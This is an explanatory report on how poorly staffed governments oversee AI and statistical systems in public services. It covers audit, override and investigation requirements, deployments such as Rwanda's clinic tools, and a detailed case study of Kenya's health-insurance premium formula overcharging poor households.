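# Can low-capacity states oversee the AI they deploy in critical services?

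## What does overseeing an AI system require, and where is it being attempted?

Governments use AI systems in a growing number of public services. Some are statistical models that score people or places, for example to predict which hospital patients will get worse, which children need help or which hillsides will give way. Others are language models, the technology behind chatbots, which a nurse or an official can consult in ordinary words. Overseeing such a system requires the ability to audit it, override it and investigate its failures, and the power to change or stop it. This is hard for any government. A government that employs very few engineers and statisticians may be unable to do it, yet some governments in that position already use AI in services on which lives depend.

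A low-capacity state is one whose public bodies have few people able to specify, test, run and correct complex technical systems. Low capacity is not the same as poverty, and its degree varies from one agency to the next. Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Centre has an AI lab that opened in April 2025 and works with data from community health workers, health centres and hospitals, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The lab is not evidence about the staff of a Rwandan water utility. *From promise to practice*, an essay from the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research body that works with governments, describes fragile infrastructure, patchy connectivity, scarce specialists and fragmented administrative data as the usual conditions in low- and middle-income countries.

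A critical service is one whose failure quickly harms many people. Health care, power, water, transport and ports, social protection and emergency warning all qualify.

Four parties are usually involved in an AI system that serves the public. The deployer is the public body that decides to use the system and answers for it. The operator is the agency, utility or clinic whose staff work with it daily. The vendor is the company that builds, hosts or maintains it. The funder pays or lends the money, and may be a development bank, aid agency, foundation or sometimes a company. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a case in which most of these parties are easy to tell apart. A country in South America's Southern Cone, which the paper does not name, scores 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 variables from seven sets of administrative records. The ministry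 for social and family policy is the deployer. Local childhood offices, which receive a monthly list of priority cases, are the operators, and an international institution was the funder.

Responsibility is often less clearly divided. The same researchers assessed a platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and in Bihar, India, where several organisations contribute the data, the models and the services. Their assessment had to ask who is responsible when a farmer receives a wrong answer, because the project's structure left this open.

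### Audit, override and investigation

An audit is a structured examination of a specific system's data, behaviour or effects that produces documented findings. A second-party audit is commissioned by the deployer or the funder, while a third-party audit is done by an auditor independent of both. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out audits and so has an interest in seeing more of them, but their account of the process is unusually concrete. In 2021 Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff in Brazil that a patient is deteriorating. The developer handed over 2,874 hospital records. Each listed the patient's sex, age and hospital sector, the model's calculated probability, the threshold for an alert, and what then happened to the patient. Without those outcomes, nobody could work out how often the warnings were right, or for which patients. The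 auditors also interviewed developers and clinical staff and reviewed the handling of personal data.

An audit needs access to records and people, and the vendor controls much of that access. It also requires knowledge of statistics, the service and some law. Finally, it needs legal authority, meaning a right in a contract or statute to demand records from someone who would rather not give them. Amnesty International lacked such a right when it tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that identifies which records belong to the same person. Although Amnesty had money and expertise, it was refused access, and it published its method and human rights findings instead.

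Time and money are more ordinary obstacles, but large ones. The audit of the Southern Cone child-welfare model began in 2019 and ended in 2020, while the model is built to produce a new list every month. Brazil has far more technical staff than most of the countries at issue here, and its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028. On Galdon Clavell and Magaard's figures, less than half of one per cent of that, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance. An audit also needs a fallback, because if the findings are bad and the service cannot run without the system, the deployer will probably keep the system.

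Override is a person's power, both under the rules and in practice, to reject or reverse an AI system's output, or to run the service without the system. A nurse uses it when she disregards an alert, and someone in a ministry uses it when they switch off the whole system. The nurse needs to see what the alert is based on and know how reliable it is for patients like the one she is treating. She also needs enough clinical skill to disagree, a rule that lets her do so without penalty, and enough time. An official who must clear a long queue quickly has the right to override but will seldom use it. Giving staff enough time also costs money, which reduces the savings that justified the system.

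At the ministry level, the fallback matters most. In 2020 England used a statistical model to award school examination grades. After students and parents protested, the government dropped the model and used teachers' assessments instead. The IGC essay cites this as a cautionary tale, but the override worked, because the teachers existed, knew their pupils and could supply grades in time. A social protection agency that has closed its district offices after automating enrolment has no comparable staff to fall back on.

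Investigation means finding out after a failure what happened and why, using evidence that the vendor does not control. Unlike in an audit, much of that evidence must be recorded before anyone knows it will be needed. The investigator needs the inputs, the output, the version of the model that produced it and a record of what the person in charge did next. If a vendor hosts the model abroad and updates it every few weeks, the version that failed may be gone before the investigation starts. Investigators need some forensic skill, since a wrong result can come from the model, bad data, a dropped connection or the person at the keyboard. They also need to act before logs expire, and they need money for work that no one has budgeted for. The service needs a fallback because someone may have to freeze the system to preserve the evidence.

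Legal authority probably matters more here than anywhere else. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives, and in 2022 a court ordered technical examinations. The examiners documented queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list to which the law confined the system. The litigants could not have learned this through a voluntary request. The farming platform in Kenya and Bihar had a different gap. Its developers worked seriously on checking answers before release, using curated question sets and human review of sensitive topics, but they had no AI-specific procedure for responding to incidents.

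All three activities require the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate advanced AI models but have no leading developer of their own, including Kenya and Nigeria. Governments in the sample had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. These bodies deal with general-purpose models rather than clinic software, so the comparison is loose, but the same weakness would be just as damaging in a health ministry.

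Having more of one of these requirements does not make up for lacking another. Amnesty's skill did not replace access, and a ministry with a full contractual right to inspect the logs is equally unable to oversee a system if it has nobody who can read them.

### What is in use, and who is behind it

Nobody knows how many AI systems low-capacity states run. The nearest thing to a count is for Latin America, where Sebastian Smart analysed 234 public algorithms in a 2024 paper on algorithmic discrimination in the region's welfare states. Galdon Clavell and Magaard still used that figure in July 2026. They add that the systems cluster in social protection, health, education, justice and public security, that 60 per cent date from the previous four years, and that there is little public information on which are still in use, which institution runs them or how well they work. The figure is therefore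 a minimum, based more on documents than on confirmed deployments. It is also ageing, and the Systems of Public Algorithms project in Bogotá has issued a newer inventory for Latin America and the Caribbean, Universidad de los Andes' *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (2025).

No such count exists for Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no similar overview for any other region of the Global South. OECD's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025) maps repositories of public algorithms worldwide, but these repositories list only the algorithms that someone has entered.

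Large partnerships between AI companies and foundations are easier to see because the partners announce them. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Gates Foundation commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to primary health care in Africa. It begins in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, which comes to about $50,000 a clinic, part of it in kind. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to give staff medical information in local languages. Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* puts the first group at more than 50 Rwandan clinics. When Bill Gates visited the country in July 2026, allAfrica still described the programme as a pilot, designed to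 support health workers, not replace them.

In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Gates Foundation made a larger commitment, pledging $200 million over four years in grants, Claude usage credits and technical support. The largest part concerns health in low- and middle-income countries, but the sum also covers life sciences, education and economic mobility, and includes programmes in the United States. The partners plan to work with health ministries on using data to deploy staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. Anthropic had already signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government in February, covering health, education and the public sector. Anthropic (2026) described it as its first multi-sector agreement with a government in Africa. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation,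 presents the agreement as a way to fit technical support, training and deployment to national priorities.

In arrangements like these, a company that gives a ministry free use of its model is both vendor and funder, and the ministry cannot threaten to withhold payment. Anthropic also says it will create benchmarks and evaluation frameworks to help governments better understand how AI systems perform on health tasks. A ministry with no testers of its own may well find these useful, though it would then be judging a vendor's product with benchmarks the vendor created. Neither OpenAI's January announcement nor Anthropic's May announcement names an independent auditor, but announcements seldom would, and the contracts may name one.

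Some independent testing of clinical tools is under way. PATH, a non-profit global health organisation, launched a trial in Kenya with Penda Health, a clinic group, of a generative AI tool for clinical decisions, with 9,000 participants. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* announced related work in Rwanda. A trial can establish whether a tool helps patients under the trial's conditions, but not who will monitor the version a ministry later buys.

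The table below gives examples by service. The details come from Galdon Clavell and Magaard, except for those on the Rwandan clinic tools and the customs entry, and "not named" means they identify no builder or payer. A system "advises" if a person must act before anything happens, and "decides" if its output takes effect unless someone steps in.

| Service | System | Who built it | Who paid | Advises or decides |
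|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Horizon 1000 clinic tools, Rwanda | OpenAI supplies technology | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | Advises health workers |
| Health | Robot Laura, Brazil | Not named | Not named; the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit | Advises, through alerts to hospital staff |
| Social protection | Child-welfare risk score, Southern Cone | Not named | An unnamed international institution | Advises, through monthly lists |
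| Ports and customs | Ghana's customs AI | See "Can officials overrule the system?" | See same section | See same section |
| Energy and water | Detection of buildings in imagery, to site off-grid power, Uganda | Not named | Support from GIZ, Germany's development agency | Advises planners |
| Disaster warning | Landslide detection and early warning, Rwanda | Not named | Support from GIZ | Advises |

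The two systems with GIZ support are among thirteen in Africa and Asia Pacific that Eticas assessed between 2022 and 2026. Most of the thirteen were at an early stage when assessed, so these rows may describe plans as much as working services. The next section covers Kenya's health-insurance algorithm, which estimates what households can afford.

The last column should offer only limited reassurance, because an override that covers only the cases on the screen misses people whom the software leaves out or ranks last. The child-welfare model, for example, suggests an alert for children in the top five per cent of estimated risk, and a caseworker then judges each case. A child just below that threshold produces no alert or file, so no official has a chance to disagree. The score in effect settles that child's case, though on paper it is only advice. Similarly, the patient whom triage software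 ranks last in a crowded clinic may go home unseen.

The public record on AI in electricity grids and water supply is very thin. The 234 Latin American algorithms are concentrated in other sectors. Of the thirteen systems in the GIZ group, one concerns electricity, and it helps planners choose sites for off-grid power rather than running a network. None concerns a water utility. The most useful document is *AI from the ground up* (Cruz, Riobó and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Inter-American Development Bank. It reports that organisations in energy, transport, water and solid waste have recently begun to adopt AI for planning, operations and maintenance. One example is a power company that trains a model on images of intact and defective equipment to find worn parts of its network. The guide also describes tools such as Energizados, for energy, and Aquadata, for water. It draws on 17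 interviews with the bank's own teams, clients and outside developers, and is meant to help people build such tools. It does not record which utilities depend on them or what happened when one went wrong. It is impossible to tell from outside whether the lack of information elsewhere reflects few deployments or little disclosure.

Thinly staffed governments have a real need that AI could help meet. OpenAI puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa at about 5.6 million, and a tool that is right most of the time may be better than a clinic with nobody to ask. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) reports on a dialogue held in May 2026 in partnership with Google and Britain's foreign ministry. Participants judged that in overstretched public systems the risk of not adopting AI is comparable to the risk of deploying it. That conclusion calls for some caution because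 Google sells AI to governments. The same participants called institutional readiness the binding constraint and wanted a clearly accountable human owner for every decision that AI supports.

The oversight required also depends on the task. The IGC essay reports a test with Zambia's statistics agency in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, sorted survey answers into the standard codes for jobs and industries. The model beat human coders on industry and on broad occupation, and could save roughly 130 working days a year. An error in this task makes a statistic less accurate, and someone can correct it later. Fraud detection, eligibility and resource allocation are the uses that recur in critical services, and for these the essay calls stronger safeguards and more specialised capacity non-negotiable.

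### The institutions that exist so far

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether governments have built anything to oversee AI systems. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for public evidence of government frameworks on AI (laws, policies, strategies), government action to carry them out, and civil-society involvement. The team combined this with outside data on conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and gave each country a score out of 100. The average is about 35. The index covers national governance and does not directly assess individual AI systems. It can therefore show whether a country has the kinds of rules and bodies that would make an audit more likely, but not whether a particular ministry could audit a particular tool.

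Its best-known finding concerns how often governments implement the AI frameworks they adopt. The researchers checked each country on 17 policy topics, such as human oversight, redress or procurement, and counted a case wherever a country had an active framework on a topic. They found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. In more than half of the southern cases, then, a government had adopted a framework but the researchers found no action to match it. The test was fairly lenient, since training courses and workshops counted as implementation, and 70 countries had those. Of the 104 countries worldwide with some active framework, only 28 had independent oversight bodies among their implementation activities, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation.

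The state's own use of AI was the weakest area of all. Of the 135 countries, 26 per cent (about 35) had frameworks for fair and accountable public procurement of AI, and 18 per cent (about 24) had frameworks requiring disclosure of the government's own algorithms. Only 15 countries, including Brazil and Chile, had both a policy on buying AI and a government initiative to carry it out. Chile's procurement directive guides officials from defining the problem through evaluating vendors to managing the contract, and it covers algorithmic auditing. A lack of disclosure weakens every kind of oversight, because auditors, journalists and patients have to know that a system exists before they can scrutinise it.

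These figures could mislead in either direction. Adams and colleagues count only what is publicly verifiable, so their index misses capable units that publish nothing. Their "Global South" category follows the United Nations list of developing economies, which includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and these countries are not short of engineers. There is no separate figure for low-capacity states, and it would be surprising if theirs were as high as 45 per cent.

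Oversight frameworks are more common than legally binding rules. In the Global South, 78 per cent of the cases rested on non-binding texts, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. Even a binding law may not cover the relevant systems. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law gives people the right to contest solely automated decisions, but a government could argue that this right doesn't apply when a tool only advises an official.

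The people closest to the evidence disagree about why the institutions are missing. In one foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme points to shortages of infrastructure, finance, technical evaluation capacity and bargaining power. In another, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the idea of a capacity deficit and says these countries lack bargaining power over technology that they depend on and cannot replace. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the root cause is money, because capacity develops where there is funded demand for it and nobody has to pay for scrutiny. The remedy depends on the cause. More training would help if the shortage is one of people, but it would do little for a ministry whose vendor can refuse its requests.

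The index covers 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Horizon 1000, Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda and its partnership with the Gates Foundation all came later, as did anything governments may have built to supervise them. Colombia's Joint Directive 007, one of the stronger measures in the index, is dated 30 September 2025, the last day of the period. It requires public bodies to publish the purpose of their algorithmic systems, the data they use and who developed them. The index could record this requirement, but could hardly show whether any agency had complied.

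## Could Kenya tell whether its health-insurance algorithm worked?

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) uses a statistical formula to set health-insurance premiums for households without a payslip. The formula tends to overestimate what poor households live on, and so to overcharge them. Consultants warned of this days before the scheme opened in October 2024, but the government went ahead. Journalists later obtained the formula's design and rebuilt the formula, so outsiders can examine this case more closely than most.

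SHA replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF). The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, recounts that salaried workers carried most of the old fund's cost through payroll deductions, and informal workers could join for a flat KSh 500 a month (about $4). A 2023 law made registration compulsory and set contributions at 2.75 per cent of household income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries, but only 17 per cent of Kenyan workers have formal jobs. The government has no reliable income records for the other 83 per cent, so it has to estimate what they earn.

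### How the formula sets a premium

A proxy means test is a statistical model that estimates how well off a household is from visible traits such as roof material and assets. Economists at the World Bank helped formalise the method in the 1990s, and governments have mostly used it to decide who gets cash or food. A cash-transfer programme only has to sort households into poor and not poor, but SHA charges a percentage of income, so it needs an income figure for every household.

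Building such a test requires a survey that records both households' traits and their income or spending. SHA used the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covers about 17,000 households. According to the methodology that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published with its audit, SHA's model predicts consumption, the total value of what a household uses, because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. The model uses 43 variables, including the sex of the household head, the wall material, the source of drinking water and whether anyone owns a bicycle. It has separate versions for urban and rural households, which can give the same trait different weights.

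Both versions are linear regressions, an old and simple technique now called machine learning. The program multiplies each answer by its own weight, or coefficient, and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of consumption per person, which the program must convert back into shillings. Statisticians use logarithms here because a few very rich households would otherwise dominate the calculation. Using logarithms also means that each answer raises or lowers the estimate by a percentage. A weight of 0.1 adds about 10 per cent.

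Volunteers called community health promoters often help people fill in the form on a phone, and the system then calculates a premium. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical farming family in Murang'a County that lives on KSh 11,000 a month. Owning a phone adds nearly KSh 3,000 to the family's estimated monthly income and owning a radio adds about KSh 1,200, while having a concrete floor subtracts about KSh 2,300. The final estimate is KSh 18,500, so the family would owe KSh 509 a month instead of the KSh 303 it should pay.

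### Why the poorest pay too much

A household's possessions only partly explain its spending. A family whose harvest has failed spends less but still has its radio and covered toilet. R-squared (R²), the usual measure of how much a regression explains, is the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Lighthouse Reports found an R² of 0.66 for the urban model and 0.46 for the rural one, both normal for tests of this kind.

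The overcharging follows from those figures. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, leaves errors that have no correlation with the predictions. The covariance between predicted and actual values therefore equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing by the variance of the actual values gives the slope that links a household's true position to its average predicted position, and this slope is R²:

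average predicted distance from the mean = R² × true distance from the mean

The formula is exact if predicted and actual values follow a joint bell curve, and a fair approximation if they roughly do. For rural households two standard deviations below the mean, the model's average prediction is only 0.46 × 2 = 0.92 standard deviations below it. For similar households in towns, the figure would be 1.32. The model also tends to place rich households too close to the mean, underestimating them.

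The size of this error in money depends on how widely consumption varies. If the standard deviation of log consumption were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, the rural household's estimated consumption would be about 1.9 times its true consumption.

The errors cancel out across the population on the logarithmic scale, so an official who checked only the average error would miss this flaw. To find it, the official would have to sort households by actual consumption and check the errors at the low and high ends separately.

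The minimum premium also changes who is affected. At 2.75 per cent, a household owes KSh 300 on a monthly income of about KSh 10,900, and every household the formula places below that income also pays KSh 300. The real survey households that Lighthouse Reports examined included an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a who sometimes skip meals for lack of food. According to the audit, their premium was more than 2.5 times the correct level. The table applies an overestimate of exactly 2.5 times to three invented households.

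| True monthly income | Correct premium | Estimated income | Premium charged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSh 4,000 | KSh 300 (2.75% would be 110) | KSh 10,000 | KSh 300 (2.75% would be 275) | 1.0 |
| KSh 8,000 | KSh 300 (2.75% would be 220) | KSh 20,000 | KSh 550 | 1.8 |
| KSh 12,000 | KSh 330 | KSh 30,000 | KSh 825 | 2.5 |

The error does not change the bill for the household on KSh 4,000, though the KSh 300 minimum already takes 7.5 per cent of its income. The bill reflects the whole error only where true income is above about KSh 10,900. Lighthouse Reports writes that any error in prediction means a wrong charge, but because of the minimum, some of the poorest households in its results would owe KSh 300 with or without an error.

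### How journalists rebuilt the model

The government published the formula in the Kenya Gazette in March 2024, but the notice did not list its indicators. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative outlet working with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, asked SHA for the variables and weights under the Access to Information Act. SHA did not acknowledge the request. The reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered SHA to answer. In November SHA sent ten pages that confirmed the survey, the variables and the form of the equation, but left out the coefficients.

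Outsiders can't calculate a family's exact premium without the coefficients, but they can estimate the coefficients if they have the same survey and equation, because ordinary least squares normally gives one set of coefficients for one set of data. The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau and separated urban and rural households. They fitted the equations to 80 per cent of the households and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent, comparing each prediction with the consumption the bureau had recorded. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

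The model overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and got it right for 16 per cent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. The reporters also calculated the exclusion error, the share of poor households that the model classifies as not poor. It was 39 per cent among the poorest 40 per cent of the population, roughly those below the official poverty line, and more than half among the poorest quarter.

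Choosing 40 per cent of households at random would miss 60 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent, so the model does better than random selection. It is also no worse than similar models. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for Australia's aid agency that put the same kind of error at between 44 and 71 per cent in four countries. Exclusion error, though, comes from programmes that either give people a benefit or refuse it. For a premium that rises with estimated income, how much the model overestimates a household's income matters more than whether it places the household above or below a cutoff.

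The reporters then looked for groups that the model treats worse, which few studies of proxy means tests have done. The model was more likely to classify poor households as better-off if they had electricity, most of their members were women, the head had finished secondary school, or they lived in a richer county. A young farmhand in Meru County who lives alone and eats less than she would like has electricity and a high-school education. The model estimated her income at nearly twice the real figure.

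The audit has limits, most of which Lighthouse Reports acknowledges. SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in undisclosed ways. Real applicants fill in an online form and may misreport what they own, although SHA says it tries to draw some answers from government databases. Recorded consumption is an estimate, so some of the apparent misclassification is probably noise in the survey. The audit also did not compare the test with other ways of setting premiums.

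Those other ways have failed in Kenya too. *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief from the KEMRI-Wellcome health research programme, examines an earlier scheme that relied heavily on village elders and health volunteers to identify poor families for free insurance. Local politicians interfered with the lists, and only 48 per cent of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration.

Pius Ng'ang'a and David Khaoya, who were close to the design, reported a lower exclusion error in a 2025 working paper, *Social protection in Kenya*. The paper used lasso regression, a related technique that discards weak variables automatically. Its abstract gave an exclusion error of 25.9 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent, well below the journalists' 39. The paper was a rare technical account of such a tool, but in May 2026, the month the investigation appeared, the publisher marked it as withdrawn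 at Ng'ang'a and Khaoya's request. The notice gives no reason, and outsiders can no longer easily examine why the two figures differ.

### The warning before launch

SHA had already hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to check the model. IDinsight spent months on the work in 2024 and delivered its final report, which the reporters obtained, at the end of September, just before the opening on 1 October. It called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty, and that economic shocks since the data were gathered had made the survey out of date. The consultants wrote that, without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate means".

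No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed repairs. The program would first sort households into low, middle and high income, then use a separate model for each tier to place them in narrower income bands. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or out of work would go into the band for incomes of KSh 5,000 to 10,000. IDinsight also wanted a way for people to contest their premiums. It estimated that the repairs would bring "a slight overall increase in model performance" and a 7 per cent improvement for low-income households. It declined to guarantee any improvement at launch or to state how accurate the new version would be.

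The journalists also rebuilt this version and got the opposite result. The original regression placed 54 per cent of households in the correct band, while the repaired system placed 47 per cent. The repaired system also overcharged a larger share of low-income households.

Both findings could be correct. IDinsight had gathered new data, while the journalists tested the two versions on the 2021 survey. If that survey misrepresents the poor, as IDinsight believed, a change that corrects for its faults could look like a mistake when tested on it. The original regression also had an advantage because it was fitted to that survey. Deciding between the two versions would require a new sample of households with carefully measured consumption. IDinsight told the journalists that it had supplied recommendations and new data to reduce the risk of overcharging, and that continuous improvement of the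 model was outside its contract.

It is also unclear whether anyone installed the repairs. IDinsight says it gave the code to the Ministry of Health, and that SHA's staff and Safaricom, a telecoms company in the consortium behind the wider digital system, were to implement it. In November 2025, more than a year later, SHA described the old regression to the journalists as its current model.

According to one source cited by The Elephant, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also warned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly. A former United Nations employee confirmed that "the organisation had advised against deploying the system in its current form". Another source described resistance inside the Ministry of Health and pressure to proceed from "a very high place". These sources are anonymous and their accounts could be self-serving, but the consultants'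 written report supports the main point that the government had been warned.

The government may have weighed the error and accepted it. David Khaoya, co-author of the withdrawn paper, worked on the early design as a health economist at Palladium, a consultancy funded by the American aid agency USAID. He told the reporters that the designers could avoid overcharging poor households, which meant undercharging some rich ones, or do the reverse. He said the government prioritised assessing the rich correctly. He argued that poor people can appeal if they are overcharged, but a rich person who pays too little will never report it.

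That preference is hard to find in the rebuilt model. Ordinary least squares pulls both ends of the distribution towards the middle, and the model undercharged most of the wealthiest households. SHA may have made a later adjustment that it has not disclosed, or officials may have accepted the overcharging of the poor. An engineer who helped to build the model recalled the government asking whether it could be given "a higher yield".

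Khaoya's argument also depends on appeals that work, and on people knowing about them and being able to wait for an answer. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant and used the automated appeal line, which turned her down without giving a reason. One refusal doesn't show how well the whole process works, but people the formula overcharged had to seek corrections themselves.

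### The Authority's defence

SHA replied on 6 May 2026, two days after publication. Its strongest point is that the new rules are, on paper, plainly fairer than those of the NHIF, the fund it replaced. Under the NHIF, according to the statement as quoted by Nairobi Leo, an informal worker on KSh 10,000 a month paid KSh 500, or 5 per cent of income, while someone on KSh 1 million paid KSh 1,700, or 0.17 per cent. The new rules would charge them KSh 300 and KSh 27,500. SHA adds that 54 per cent of formally employed contributors now pay less, but those contributors have payslips, so their incomes don't need to be estimated and their savings are no evidence about the formula. An informal worker pays less than the old KSh 500 only if the formula estimates their income at below about KSh 18,200 a month.

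SHA also called proxy means testing a globally recognised best practice and named Colombia and Indonesia as users. It mentioned means testing for Medicaid in the United States and Universal Credit in Britain too, but these programmes assess people's actual income. SHA said that universities, research institutes and development partners had contributed to the design, and that it had used technical input from outside experts. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) also quotes the authority as saying that some of the questions the journalists highlighted were for future modelling and did not affect current premiums. If so, the reconstruction may include variables that the live system does not use. However, SHA itself had supplied the list of variables, and the press coverage of its statement does not identify the unused ones.

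The statement included data on what people are charged. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that SHA assesses 45 per cent of informal households at KSh 300 to 500 a month and 47 per cent at KSh 501 to 850. Another 7.1 per cent owe between KSh 1,001 and 3,499, and 0.4 per cent owe more than KSh 3,500. SHA took these figures as proof that it does not force households into high payments.

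Most premiums are low in absolute terms, and the extreme bills that circulated on social media must be rare. But we cannot tell from the distribution of premiums whether households are in the right bands. A model that gave every family the same middling estimate would also produce low premiums. By SHA's own figures, more than half of informal households owe more than the old fund's flat charge of KSh 500, although Kenya's Ministry of Health (2025) had presented the new KSh 300 minimum as a reduction from that charge.

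SHA says it groups households with similar incomes and charges the lowest rate in each group, to allow for errors in the estimate. This adjustment could matter a great deal, because the journalists tested the model's estimates and not the final bills. Yet many of the poor Nairobi residents in the investigation owed KSh 650 a month, which implies an income of about KSh 23,600 before any reduction. That income is not at the bottom of any band SHA has published. Either the groups are narrower than the published bands or the adjustment works in some other way.

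SHA uses records from the State Department for Social Protection to identify the very poor households whose premiums the government pays in full. Others can pay in instalments. SHA conceded that no data system is flawless, told members who felt wronged to appeal, and promised shorter reviews, clearer decisions and a channel for settling disputes. It also said it would keep refining the tool as more household data came in (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*).

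The journalists responded the next day in a statement covered in People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026). They said they had sent SHA detailed questions before publication but heard nothing until the story was out, and that SHA's reply did not refute their findings. They were right on the central matter, because SHA had published no error rate for poor households, either from its own tests or from anyone else's.

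### What has changed since

The basic rules have not changed. *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check that allAfrica republished on 25 November, describes the same questionnaire, the same 2.75 per cent and the same minimum. SHA may have altered the weights or the banding since May, but an outsider could not tell. In February 2025, long before the investigation, Deputy President Kithure Kindiki responded to complaints from members of parliament by promising to "relook at and adjust" the tool so that motorcycle-taxi riders would not face charges they could not afford, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* (2025).

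Registration figures are little help in judging whether the formula works. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million people had registered. For the period to 31 March, SHA reported 16.8 million principal members, with 4.2 million in the formal sector and 12.6 million in the informal sector, but 4.78 million active contributors. If nearly all the formal-sector members pay through their employers, only about 600,000 informal-sector members are contributing.

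The premiums must account for some of this, but Nation's *Where's the truth?* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of registered informal members were active under the NHIF, which charged them a flat rate. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals and is one of the formula's harshest critics, also points to irregular incomes, missing identity documents and weak enforcement. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare payment rates among households with similar real incomes but different premiums.

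Kenya has the means to run a better test. Its statistics bureau already measures household consumption, and SHA holds the premium records. Measuring the consumption of a few thousand registered households and comparing it with their premiums would give the error rate that IDinsight could not supply in 2024. Kenya has the survey staff and statisticians to do this, and the model is about as simple as a predictive model can be. The task would be much harder for a government that bought a more complex system from a vendor with no obligation to disclose the design.

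Kenya could therefore detect the error, and the consultants did so before the first premium fell due. They could not say exactly how large it would be, but they knew its direction and who would bear it. The government failed to act on that knowledge. After receiving the report, it could have charged every informal household the minimum until new data arrived, or opened the scheme for salaried workers first. Either option would have reduced revenue or delayed the scheme, and according to one of the anonymous sources, Ruto wanted to finish in months a reform that needed years. IDinsight could recommend changes but had no power to delay the launch.

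In July 2026 Ruto announced the end of a different means test, the one used to fund university students, as reported in allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). He said the model had brought most universities close to shutting down. Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to reconsider SHA as well, but the government maintained that the new health scheme was expanding access to care.

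## How often are deployed systems audited, and what do audits find?

Kenya's premium formula has had more outside scrutiny than most algorithms in low-capacity states. In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted the published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, or roughly ten to fifteen on the strictest definition.

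### What the count includes

This count includes only independent audits of systems that are in use or nearly so. It excludes journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and surveys of national readiness. The journalistic reconstruction of Kenya's formula would therefore not qualify, although it measured error rates on real households.

Most of the clear cases come from Latin America, including the audit of the Brazilian hospital system Robot Laura and the court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires also used published methodology to reconstruct a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found contaminated training data. In India, three academic audits tested commercial face and speech recognition services on Indian faces and voices, but none covered a government-run system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found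 no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

Latin America has 234 known public algorithms, so three published audits would be a rate of just over 1 per cent, though Robot Laura, a company's product, may not be among the 234. GobLab, a research group at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has also assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published summaries. Counting these assessments would raise the rate to about 6 per cent.

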